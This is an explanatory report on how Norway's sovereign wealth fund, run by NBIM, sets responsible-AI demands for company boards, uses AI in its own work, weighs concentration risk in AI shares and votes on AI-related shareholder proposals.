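# Norges Bank Investment Management and responsible AI: what it asks of companies and how it uses its votes

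## What is Norges Bank Investment Management, and what does it ask company boards to do about AI?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is the part of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, that manages the Government Pension Fund Global, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Many people call it the oil fund because the state pays into it the petroleum revenue that it does not spend through the national budget. According to NBIM's half-year report on the fund, *The investments* (2026), the Storting (Norway's parliament) has established the legal framework, and the Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for the fund and issues the mandate. Norges Bank's Executive Board has delegated day-to-day management to NBIM, which invests all of the money outside Norway.

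The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It had lost 278 billion kroner on its investments that quarter, which The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) put at more than 30 billion US dollars. At that exchange rate, the whole fund was worth about 2.4 trillion dollars. At the end of June, shares made up 72.1 percent of the fund and technology companies made up 32.2 percent of the shares, so about 23 percent of the fund was in technology. That was roughly double the 11.9 percent that Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* reported for the end of 2022, shortly before NBIM took up responsible AI.

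Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) says in its February 2026 responsible investment report that its objective is the highest possible return with acceptable risk. Within that objective, it must manage the fund with high transparency and follow internationally recognised standards for responsible investment. So when NBIM asks a company to take better care of its customers or the climate, it presents the request as a matter of long-term return.

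The share portfolio covers around 7,200 companies, and on average the fund owns 1.5 percent of all listed companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment areas*. NBIM may not hold more than 10 percent of the shares in any listed company, except real estate companies. In 2023 Reuters counted the fund among the ten largest investors in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, but with stakes of this size it cannot decide a contested vote alone.

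### How a minority shareholder exerts influence

Norges Bank Investment Management acknowledges on its page about sustainability due diligence that as a minority investor it "cannot direct companies to take action", but it has several ways to persuade them.

NBIM's broadest tool is its work on market standards. It answers public consultations and meets regulators, stock exchanges and international bodies, but does not approach members of parliament or foreign governments. NBIM also publishes standing documents called expectations, which set out how company boards should handle sustainability topics such as climate change or human rights. Its position papers cover corporate governance questions such as the independence of directors. It engages with companies by putting its views to boards or management in meetings and letters. It also votes at shareholder meetings and publishes its voting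 intentions five days before each one. Finally, NBIM can decide to sell its holding in a company because of the financial risk it sees in the company's conduct or business model, which is called risk-based divestment. Ethical exclusion is a separate process that bars companies from the fund under guidelines from the Ministry of Finance. A government committee began reviewing those guidelines in November 2025.

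Each quarter NBIM screens the companies it owns with metrics based on its expectations. It also gives companies "expectation scores", which measure whether their public reporting on important sustainability issues is in line with those expectations. The scores inform both its votes and its choice of companies to engage with. If a company does not improve, NBIM can vote against directors or support a shareholder proposal (a request that shareholders put on the ballot of the annual meeting). If the financial risk remains, it can consider selling. NBIM does not collaborate with other investors on voting, so they can follow its votes only because it publishes them in advance. Whether the expectations cover AI matters because they determine much of what NBIM measures.

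### What the 2023 AI document contains

NBIM's main text on the subject is *Responsible artificial intelligence* (the 2023 AI document), listed under 15 August 2023 (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2023). Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, wrote it with the corporate governance team. They presented it that month during Arendal Week, an annual Norwegian festival of public debate. They appeared with Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, Sven Størmer Thaulow of the media group Schibsted and Inga Strümke, an AI researcher at the university NTNU. Liv Dingsør, head of the organisation Digital Norway, moderated (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Panel discussion*, 2023).

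Norges Bank Investment Management (2024) attributed the timing to a sharp rise in attention to AI, especially generative AI, in 2023. NBIM thought investors should state clearly that companies must develop and use AI responsibly. It sent the text to the boards of 60 of the fund's largest companies.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho begin with the fund's own interest. They write that AI can bring companies significant gains, along with "severe and uncharted risks". Companies themselves may face regulatory, operational or reputational trouble. People outside the company may be harmed through damage to their privacy, security or personal freedom, through discrimination, or through large-scale misinformation and manipulation. An investor that means to hold shares in thousands of companies for decades is more likely than an investor in a single company to bear the cost of such outside harm through its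 other holdings. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not say this outright, but it is the natural reading of their description of the fund as a "long-term, diversified financial investor".

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho then argue that the fund would benefit from comprehensive and coherent rules on AI, because such rules make markets more predictable and allow companies to innovate safely. They say companies can plan better if they know who is liable when an AI system causes damage, and that clear safety standards would reduce the damage in the first place. They mention that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body, but stop short of proposing one themselves. They give no figures to support these arguments. Rules that prevent harm could also lower the profits of the technology companies in which the fund now has nearly a quarter of its value, and they do not discuss how they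 would weigh these effects against each other.

The demands on companies fall under three headings. The first is board accountability. The board is accountable for how the company develops and uses AI, and has to balance the competitive case for new technology against the risks, including those to people and society. It needs expertise and resources in proportion to the company's exposure to AI. For example, directors of a company that trains its own models would have to be able to question the engineers, while directors of a timber company with a chatbot on its website would need much less expertise. The board should also oversee the company's AI policies, which the company should tailor to how it uses AI and update regularly, and the company's culture, so that staff follow those policies.

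Under transparency and explainability, companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested the AI systems they "develop or use", and how those systems align with human values and intent. The word "use" extends this to systems bought from suppliers, so a company cannot simply answer that the supplier knows how the system works. Auditors, regulators and other trusted third parties should get enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. People should be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system or synthetic content, learn how AI contributed to outcomes that affect them, and have access to remedy when something goes wrong. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho concede that explainability becomes harder as models grow more complex, but they do not say what a company should do if it cannot explain its model.

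The third heading, risk management, contains the most specific demands. Companies should evaluate the limitations of their systems and the likely consequences of failure. They should protect privacy, security and non-discrimination, and keep effective human oversight and control. Systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people, society or the business need additional controls. Independent outsiders should verify the AI systems, guidelines and risk processes, and audit them regularly. Companies are also responsible for harm they cause or contribute to along the value chain, and should take particular care over people in vulnerable situations, such as children.

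Tangen and Smith Ihenacho refer to four international texts that contain much of the detail. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover business conduct in general, as do the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI cover AI specifically. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.) None of the four legally binds companies, but they are useful to NBIM because governments have already endorsed them, so a board in Texas or Seoul cannot easily dismiss the demands as Norwegian preferences.

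All companies have to approach AI responsibly, but Tangen and Smith Ihenacho place a "particular responsibility" on those that develop or own AI systems. They also encourage companies, especially these, to deal constructively and openly with regulators and standard setters. Smith Ihenacho explained the reasoning to Reuters in August 2023. She called the voluntary commitments that large US technology companies had just made to the White House "a good start", but said proper regulation was not yet in place and saw room for investors to fill the gap. In 2023 NBIM itself joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability and a World Economic Forum project on how investors can promote responsible AI.

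### An example: a bank that uses AI to decide on loans

A bank might use an AI model to accept or refuse applications for consumer loans. Smith Ihenacho used a similar case to explain the demand for transparency to Reuters, saying that a person who is turned down should be able to go back and ask, "Why did I not get the loan?" The 2023 AI document provides the principles for such a case, and the following is one reasonable way to apply them.

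The directors would first need to know that the model exists and what it decides. In Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho explained that NBIM wants the board as a group to understand how the company uses AI, and does not ask for one AI expert on each board. The board should be able to answer questions such as "Are we high risk or low risk? Where does AI meet customers?" This bank would have to answer that its risk is high, because a refusal can leave a customer without a home or a car, and a biased model could shut out whole groups of people.

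The board would then need a policy on which applications the model may decide alone and which must go to a loan officer. It would also need a file on the model, covering the data used to build it, the tests the bank ran and the error rates it found, even if an outside supplier built the system. The tests should show whether the model refuses creditworthy applicants from some groups more often than others. They should also check the model's limits. For example, a model trained on data from years of low unemployment may misjudge applicants in a recession. If the model fails, staff must be able to take over the decisions.

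The bank should tell rejected applicants why it refused them and that AI played a part in the decision. Applicants need a way to correct wrong data and have a person review the case, and the bank should provide a remedy if it was at fault. An independent auditor would regularly check the model and its controls, and the financial regulator would have access to the same material. The bank could do far less to govern an AI tool that summarises the minutes of internal meetings, because Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask for governance in proportion to the possible impact.

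### What the text leaves open

The bank's directors would not learn from the guidance how large a difference in refusal rates between groups is acceptable, or how often regular audits should happen. NBIM set no numerical thresholds or deadlines and gave companies no reporting template. It has been much more exact on climate. In the same year, it told all companies that they should have net zero targets by 2040, and it publishes on its website whether the companies it engages with on climate have set a science-based target. Outsiders cannot check whether a board has enough AI expertise for its exposure in the way they can check whether a company has set such a target.

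One reason for the looser approach is that the fund held shares in about 9,200 companies at the time, from banks to mines, and few numerical rules would make sense for all of them. The technology was also changing fast, and NBIM says that, as a matter of principle, it does not micromanage boards. But this approach also lets a company adopt a short policy, assign AI to an existing committee and plausibly claim to have done what NBIM asked.

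Catastrophic risk is the other large omission. Some AI researchers and company leaders were warning in 2023 that advanced systems could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Next Web's *Norwegian wealth fund warns of AI risks while reeling in billions* (2023) observed that NBIM did not go so far as to mention "the doom of humankind". NBIM comes closest when it calls for additional controls on systems with particularly severe risks, and more generally for human oversight and alignment with human values. A bank could apply these demands to its lending model fairly easily. NBIM places particular responsibility on companies that train the most capable models, but its demands give them little guidance because they do not specify which dangers to test for or what result should stop a company from releasing a model.

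### A view rather than an expectation

NBIM issued the 2023 AI document in a series that Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our views* describes as "point-in-time opinions on topical issues". These views rank below its expectations, which NBIM has published since 2008. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Expectation documents* listed eight of them in June 2026, one each on climate change, nature, human rights, children's rights, corruption, tax, the treatment of employees and the interests of consumers. AI has no expectation document of its own, and it is not the subject of any paper in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Position papers*, where the newest dates from 2021. The views that Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) had published by the start of September that year dealt with employee share ownership and environmental certificates.

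Outsiders nevertheless described the view as expectations. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) summarised it under that label for corporate governance professionals. Reuters also wrote of "expectations", with some reason, because its story probably drew on two documents. It described a document due that Wednesday on consumers' interests, with a heavy focus on AI, whereas the view is dated the Tuesday. But Reuters also reported a demand for proactive management of AI-related risks, which matches the wording of the view.

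The second text would be Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, which does belong to the formal series and has a section on data governance, privacy and responsible AI, so part of what Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask has the status of an expectation. Under it, companies should have policies for data and AI, human oversight and control, extra safeguards where the risks are particularly severe, and steps to find and correct harmful bias. They should also tell affected people how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems. *Consumer interests* omits other parts of the view, namely AI expertise on the board, independent verification and regular audit, and the particular responsibility of developers. It is also narrower in focus, as NBIM pays particular attention to companies that depend on consumers or significantly affect them, such as those in health care, technology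 and consumer finance. That description fits the lending bank well, but it fits a manufacturer that uses AI to run its factories much less.

The difference affects scoring because NBIM bases its screening metrics and expectation scores on the expectations. AI can therefore enter them through the document on consumer interests, while a view has no stated role. Even that route looks narrow, because NBIM's examples of what companies might report on data governance, privacy and AI are the numbers of verified human users, data breaches, requests to remove content or hand over information, and privacy complaints. A company could report all these figures without revealing anything about how it tests or supervises its AI systems. NBIM's table of risk-based divestments for 2025 also has a row for consumer interests but none for AI.

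The distinction is less clear in voting. NBIM bases its votes on its position papers for the topics they cover, and it revises its voting guidelines partly to put its expectations and positions into effect. It generally supports shareholder proposals that point to material gaps, especially where a company lags its peers or NBIM's expectations. The 2023 AI document is a view, which NBIM does not use to set voting rules, so a company that ignores it breaks no such rule. NBIM can still vote against directors who, in its judgement, have failed to oversee a material risk, and AI could be such a risk. According to The Next Web, Tangen told the *Financial Times* at the time that NBIM would vote against companies that failed to bring AI expertise onto their boards. A press report three weeks later, excerpted in Slashdot's *Norway's Oil Fund Is Sending a Message To Companies on AI* (2023), said more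 cautiously that NBIM "could" vote against companies that do nothing.

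## How does the fund use AI itself, and what has its chief executive said about it?

Many of the companies that NBIM asks to handle AI responsibly are also the fund's largest investments. According to NBIM's *Press conference 12 August* (2026), its Nvidia shares were worth 612 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, followed by Apple at 522 billion, Alphabet at 499 billion and Microsoft at 347 billion. Amazon (315 billion) and Broadcom (232 billion) were also among the seven largest holdings. Together, these six companies made up about 11 percent of the fund. But the fund owned only 1.28 percent of Nvidia and 1.27 percent of Microsoft, according to The Standard's *Norway wealth fund posts record US184b profit in H1*, so its votes matter much less to these companies than their performance matters to the fund.

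Tangen told parliament on 5 May that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest US technology companies in five years (Tangen, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). The fund's technology shares returned 25.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 13.0 percent for all its shares (NBIM, *Half-year report 2026*, 2026).

### Concentration and the risk of a fall in AI shares

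The fund's exposure to technology companies can grow without NBIM deciding to buy more of their shares. The Ministry of Finance measures the fund against an index that weights companies mostly by market value, and NBIM stays close to that index. When technology shares rise faster than others, they take up more of the portfolio. Tangen told parliament that the ten largest companies, seven of them US technology firms, made up 21.3 percent of the fund's shares at the end of 2025, and that the fund had never been so concentrated before.

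In February 2026 the ministry asked Norges Bank to assess this concentration. The bank published its reply, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), on 2 September, signed by its governor, Ida Wolden Bache, and Tangen. They wrote that expectations about AI had reinforced the concentration, and that many of the largest companies depend on the return on AI infrastructure, access to advanced chips, and US technology regulation. A shock to any of these could hit a large part of the index at once. Listing regulation as a risk is awkward for the fund, which called for comprehensive rules on AI in its 2023 AI document.

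Bache and Tangen nevertheless advised against a cap on any sector or company. Investors also price companies outside the technology sector on the expected benefits of AI, so a sector cap would miss part of the exposure. A company cap would stop working if the company split in two. Their argument that caps would have reduced returns is weaker. In Norges Bank's calculations for 1994 to 2026, a cap of 0.25 percent per company lowered the annual return only from 8.80 to 8.67 percent, and a cap of 3 percent raised it to 8.82 percent. They concluded that the fund must accept the risk as a feature of a market-weighted index, though they saw reason to consider putting more money into unlisted assets over time.

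NBIM's *Stress testing* estimates how much the fund could lose in an "AI correction", in which heavy spending on AI fails to deliver the productivity gains that investors expect. NBIM's analysts assumed lower expected cash flows and a higher equity risk premium (the extra return that investors demand for holding shares), and applied those changes to the portfolio as it stood at the end of 2025. In this scenario, shares lose 53 percent, bonds gain 10 percent because central banks cut interest rates, and the fund as a whole loses 35 percent, or 7,439 billion kroner. A similar scenario a year earlier produced a loss of 18 percent. NBIM made the newer scenario harsher because AI spending and market concentration had both grown. It chooses scenarios that are severe and unlikely, so the 35 percent is not a forecast.

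Actual losses have been much smaller. NRK reported that Trond Grande, NBIM's deputy chief executive, attributed the slightly negative result for the third quarter of 2026 to bonds, with shares almost flat. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported on 6 November that the fund had lost about 8 percent in slightly more than four months, mainly because of US companies.

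### AI in NBIM's daily work

NBIM's *Strategy 28*, the plan for 2026 to 2028, describes the organisation as "all-in on AI". NBIM wants to be at the forefront of applying "responsible AI" in asset management and to halve its manual processes, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*. It plans to create "digital colleagues" for routine tasks and to build AI tools for complex analysis. It already automates 98 percent of its 49 million transactions a year, which leaves almost a million that are not automated.

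Some uses are central to investing. NBIM's *Two years into Strategy 25* describes AI that helps predict changes in share indices and reinvest dividends. Index funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins an index, so an investor who predicts the change can buy earlier and may pay less. Under the new strategy, NBIM will also use language models to look for signs of misleading accounts, so that it can hold less of companies it expects to do badly.

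NBIM gave all its staff access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on the evening of the model's release in August 2025, and its AI team talks regularly with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Senior leaders pushed for the use of AI. Oscar Hjelde, an AI engineer at NBIM, said in The Asset's *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* that the work began with persuading them.

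Tangen told parliament that by May 2026 all 680 employees used AI daily and more than half wrote code with AI tools. He also said that NBIM had reached its target of raising productivity by more than 20 percent. That figure comes from an internal survey of employees about their own use, so it measures how much they think AI helps them, which may differ from how much more they get done. Employees also have a reason to answer favourably. According to Novyny.LIVE's *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*, which cites Bloomberg, Tangen said that using AI "isn't voluntary" and that people who do not use it will never be promoted or get a job at NBIM.

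Tangen said NBIM cut its trading costs by 30 percent, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025. IPE, a pensions magazine, dated the saving to 2020 to 2025. Tangen credited a range of measures, with AI as a significant part, but gave no separate figure for AI.

An NBIM spokeswoman told IPE that headcount should stay broadly stable, and called AI a "force multiplier" for employees (*Norway SWF aims to halve manual processes through AI use*). NBIM is still hiring AI specialists. Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026) reports that 119 people applied for a job in NBIM's AI group in January 2026. Only 12 were women, 104 were men, and three did not state their gender. This was a single vacancy, so the figures are weak evidence about NBIM's recruitment in general. In October all ten members of the group were men, which Tangen called awkward.

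### How language models screen new holdings

NBIM's most detailed public account of its own AI concerns risk monitoring. It already screened companies every quarter and followed the news about them every day. In 2025 it added large language models that check every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* describes the process, which works roughly as follows:

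1. The fund buys shares in a company that it did not own before, and a language model scans public information about it, including sources that commercial data providers usually do not cover.
2. If the model finds signs of a risk on one of NBIM's key themes, it searches further and writes a summary that puts the findings in context.
3. Within 24 hours of the purchase, the system flags possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff receive a daily risk assessment of the previous day's investments.
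4. Staff review the information and judge whether the risk matters financially. NBIM states that they always do this before any investment or risk decision.
5. NBIM then chooses among its usual responses. It can do nothing, share the information internally, talk to the company, inform the Council on Ethics (the independent body that monitors the fund's investments on ethical grounds) or sell the shares.

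The process helps most with small companies in emerging markets, where a local newspaper may be the only outlet to report a scandal. Suppose the fund buys shares in a small clothing manufacturer and a regional paper has reported that the factory confiscates workers' passports. An analyst in Oslo who does not read the language would probably miss the article. A model could find and summarise it the same day, and the analyst could then check whether the report is credible and concerns the right company.

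NBIM reports that "in multiple instances" it sold such investments before the wider market reacted, avoiding potential losses. It does not say how many it sold or how much it saved. In its table of results for 2025, four kinds of monitoring led to 58 decisions to sell or not to invest, but the table does not show how many of these began with an AI flag. Without the number of false alarms and missed cases, outsiders cannot judge how accurate the screening is. Human review can catch a false alarm, but it offers less protection when the model misses a risk, because there is no flag to review. The quarterly and daily checks might still catch it later.

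NBIM uses AI in other ways in its work as a responsible owner. AI helps portfolio managers prepare for company meetings, extracts sustainability data, and estimates key figures for companies that do not report them. NBIM has also used AI to study its own meetings with companies about climate.

### What Tangen has said about AI

In 2023 Tangen called on governments to regulate AI and said that companies that ignored the technology were disqualifying themselves. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled investors in US technology shares, he had no plans to change the fund's US or Chinese technology holdings, according to AsianInvestor's *World’s largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*.

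In 2026 Tangen spoke often about jobs and public acceptance of AI. RTÉ's *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks* reported that on 28 April he urged companies to use AI to "lift everybody up" and not only to cut jobs, because layoffs could cause a backlash. A week later, he told parliament that AI was the most important development in the world and that Norway had not truly understood what it meant. The risk he discussed in most detail was that attackers also use AI, which he described as a race in cybersecurity. In June, *Han leder Norges stenrige oliefond* (Karlsson, 2026) reported that he expected AI to change society and business fundamentally and feared a popular revolt against it.

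Tangen's statements on share prices changed over the summer. In May he declined to tell parliament whether he thought technology shares were in a bubble. On 11 August, in *The Finance Speech* (Tangen, 2026), he told an audience at Arendal Week that many AI companies were priced as if they would earn enormous profits. He described what might happen if "the AI bubble" burst while a trade war between the United States and China escalated. In a crisis like the Great Depression, he said, the fund's shares could lose at least 80 percent of their value, or more than 12,000 billion kroner. He called this a simplified picture and added that central banks now have tools that make a full depression less likely. He also told the news agency NTB that different things used to go wrong at different companies, but now a single thing could damage many of them at once (Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026)).

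Tangen's emphasis seems to have moved from regulation towards adoption and financial risk. He did not ask governments to regulate AI in either his statement to parliament or his August speech, although both discussed AI's importance and dangers. He told parliament that "our people are using AI as a tool and doing their jobs better". However, he also called for responsible use when he warned companies not to use AI only to cut jobs, and the new strategy keeps the phrase "responsible AI". He has not withdrawn his call for regulation, and the occasions may partly explain why he did not repeat it, since one speech was about managing the fund and the other about preparing for a financial crisis.

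Politics may be part of the reason. NBIM writes in its strategy that the fund should not be perceived as a political instrument, and Bache and Tangen told the ministry that it had become more important for the fund to be seen as a financial investor. A public call for AI regulation could look like Norwegian state pressure on US companies. Neither Tangen nor NBIM has given this explanation.

### NBIM's disclosure compared with its own guidance

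NBIM wrote its 2023 AI document for companies and is not bound by it. But the document's three headings (board accountability, transparency and explainability, and risk management) are fair standards for judging what NBIM publishes about its own AI.

NBIM does reasonably well on human oversight and basic openness. It explains what the screening is for, when it happens and that people review the results. The English version of Tangen's August speech has a note saying that AI translated it, in line with the demand that people be able to recognise synthetic content.

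NBIM discloses less about how the screening works. In its account of the process, it does not name the model, describe how it tested the system or give error rates. It also does not say whether a company learns that an AI flag contributed to a sale, or whether a company can correct a figure that AI has estimated for it. The ability to correct figures matters because NBIM's expectation scores depend on such data and inform its votes. The possible harm is smaller than when a bank refuses someone a loan, so less disclosure may be proportionate.

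The Executive Board of Norges Bank adopted the strategy for 2023 to 2025, which had technology as one of its five pillars, according to NBIM's *Strategy 25 close out report*. This shows that the board approved the general direction, but not what expertise the directors have in AI or how often they review the systems. Tangen did not cover either point when he described NBIM's use of AI to parliament.

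In the 2023 AI document, NBIM also asks for independent verification and regular audits. An external auditor verifies the information about responsible investment in Norges Bank's annual report, but this is not a test of the AI system used for part of that work. NBIM mentions no independent test in its description of the screening. It may well test and audit its models internally, but outsiders cannot tell from that description.

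## How has the fund voted on shareholder proposals about AI?

Between December 2023 and mid-2026, NBIM supported 14 and opposed 19 of the 33 shareholder proposals in the table below. The proposals concerned AI or closely related services at nine US companies. NBIM supported most requests for reports on misinformation, privacy and human rights, but opposed every proposal on training data, on energy and climate, and on how the board itself oversees AI.

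### The test NBIM applies

NBIM's general position, quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *NBIM Touts Governance, Activism Track Record in 2024*, is to vote with the board but consider shareholder proposals that raise material concerns in line with the fund's financial interests. In 2024 it followed the board's recommendation on 95 percent of all resolutions.

NBIM attaches a vote rationale, a standard explanation from its voting guidelines, to most votes against a board's recommendation and to many votes against shareholder proposals. According to these rationales, NBIM considers supporting a sustainability proposal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be material to the company or important for its sector. The company must have a significant gap in how it manages or reports that risk. The proposal must also ask for reasonable disclosure, without dictating strategy, detailed methods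 or an unrealistic timetable.

At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2024, NBIM voted against a proposal for a report on the use of the company's AI in oil and gas production because it did not consider the risk material. It also voted against a proposal for a report on the sourcing of AI training data because it saw no significant gap. It supported a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation because Microsoft's disclosure did not meet NBIM's needs as an investor. The proposals on training data and misinformation had almost the same wording. Both called for an annual report on the risks to the company and the public, the steps Microsoft was taking and how it measured their effect. NBIM must have judged Microsoft's existing disclosure differently on the two topics, but the standard text does not show what it found sufficient on training data but lacking on misinformation.

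NBIM may vote against a proposal even if it is not satisfied with the company. Its *Our voting* explains that NBIM uses votes to address the companies most out of line with its expectations. Its voting guidelines may therefore be less demanding than its expectations, and NBIM intends to make the guidelines stricter over time.

NBIM's support for sustainability proposals in general has fallen, from 160 of 472 in 2024 (34 percent) to 73 of 316 in 2025 (23 percent). In an explanation quoted by IPE, NBIM attributed the fall to the quality of the proposals, which it said appeared "misdirected or lacking materiality". The totals alone cannot show whether NBIM also became stricter.

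### The votes

*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) compares how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals up to February 2025. The table combines Stewart and Meng's findings with NBIM's voting records. They also calculated support among independent shareholders, excluding founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. The table gives that figure in brackets where it differs from total support.

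The 2025 results come from ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*, BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon investors again reject all shareholder proposals* (2025) and Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), which also gives the Palantir figure. A dash marks a missing rationale or result. The table omits Alphabet's and Meta's 2025 meetings and Amazon's 2026 meeting.

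| Meeting | Request | NBIM's vote | Rationale | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Dec 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For | Disclosure gap | 21% |
| Apple, Feb 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | – | 38% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Against | No significant gap | 10% (11%) |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | – | 17% (54%) |
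| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | – | 14% (46%) |
| Warner Bros. Discovery, June 2024 | Report on AI use and board oversight | For | – | 24% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on AI use and board oversight | For | – | 43% |
| Chipotle, June 2024 | Report on AI, automation and the workforce | Against | No significant gap | 19% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Add AI to the audit committee's charter | Against | Probably too prescriptive | 7% (19%) |
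| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | – | 18% (46%) |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | – | 19% (48%) |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on AI in oil and gas | Against | Not material | 10% |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | Disclosure gap | 19% |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on AI data sourcing | Against | No significant gap | 36% |
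| Apple, Feb 2025 | Report on AI training data | Against | No significant gap | 12% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gap | 23.2% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Outside assessment of board oversight of AI and human rights | Against | No significant gap | Failed |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on AI training data | Against | No significant gap | Failed |
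| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Report on censorship in generative AI | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | Against | No significant gap | Over 26% |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Report on AI in oil and gas | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on AI training data | Against | No significant gap | – |
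| Meta, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For | Disclosure gap | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI energy demand | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data privacy risks | For | Disclosure gap | – |
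| Alphabet, June 2026 | Add AI risk to the audit committee's charter | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | For | Disclosure gap | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI training data | Against | No significant gap | – |
| Palantir, 2026 | Outside assessment of human rights due diligence | For | Disclosure gap | – |
| Palantir, 2026 | Report on human rights impact assessment | For | Disclosure gap | (56%) |

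NBIM supported nine of the 15 proposals that Stewart and Meng studied, or 60 percent. The 15 European managers in their sample supported 77 percent on average, and the 20 US managers supported 30 percent. BlackRock supported one proposal, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. So NBIM is more willing than the largest US managers to vote against technology companies on AI, but it was among the three least willing European managers in the sample.

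There is little sign that NBIM has become stricter about AI proposals. It supported eight of the 13 proposals in 2024, none of the eight in 2025 and five of the 11 in 2026. But the 2025 figure leaves out Alphabet and Meta, where it had supported most AI proposals a year earlier. It is fairer to compare its votes on similar requests in different years. NBIM supported a misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2024 and a similar one in 2026. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, it also supported a request for Microsoft to report on its operations in countries with significant human rights concerns. Those are too few cases to rule out a change, but they fit NBIM's explanation that the proposals themselves had changed.

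### Which topics NBIM supports

NBIM voted the same way on all proposals within each topic except human rights, where it supported four and opposed one. It supported all five proposals on misinformation, both on privacy, and all three that asked for a general report on how a company uses AI (at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery). It opposed all six on training data, all six on energy, climate or water, and all four on changing or assessing the board's oversight of AI. It also opposed the proposals on Chipotle's workforce and on censorship at Microsoft.

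The vote against was on Microsoft's human rights due diligence, the process by which a company finds and prevents harm to people connected with its business. NBIM lists the item as "Human Rights Risk Assessment", which must be the due diligence proposal because Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* describes only one on the ballot. NBIM supported a separate proposal for a report on operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. The two votes explain why press reports about the meeting appear to conflict. Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters on 30 November 2025 that NBIM would support a human rights proposal at Microsoft, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway sovereign wealth fund backs Microsoft over Israel human rights concerns* said it had voted against one.

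NBIM's stated reason was that Microsoft had no significant gap. Earlier that year, Microsoft had disabled some software used by the Israeli military after finding that its cloud held data from mass surveillance of civilians. NBIM may have taken this as evidence that Microsoft's process worked. The shareholders behind the proposal drew the opposite conclusion. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argued that Microsoft's first review missed the misuse, and that a second review found it only after journalists reported it.

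In 2026 NBIM supported a proposal for a report on due diligence at Meta. It also supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, though the third was about political spending. These votes suggest that NBIM considers the subject material and thinks Microsoft handles it better than Meta or Palantir do.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote on human rights due diligence again on 8 December 2026. The lead filer now has 55 co-filers, and together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. Their new complaint is that the summary of the second review that Microsoft published in June 2026 left out its method and specific findings. NBIM's voting intention was due on 3 December under its five-day rule. Support for the proposal would mean that NBIM now sees a gap it did not see in 2025.

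The votes on training data are harder to reconcile with NBIM's own demand that companies explain how they trained their systems. Aberdeen, a British asset manager, saw a gap at Microsoft and supported the 2024 proposal there because the company had pledged to prevent copyright infringement without giving a detailed strategy. Aviva opposed it, agreeing with NBIM that Microsoft already did enough. The wording of some proposals may also have discouraged investors from supporting them. The one at Apple in 2025 asked about risks from "Apple's unethical or improper usage of external data", which presumed misconduct. But NBIM did not object to the wording. It has found no significant gap at any of the five companies where it voted on this question, although they differ in how they build AI and what they publish about it.

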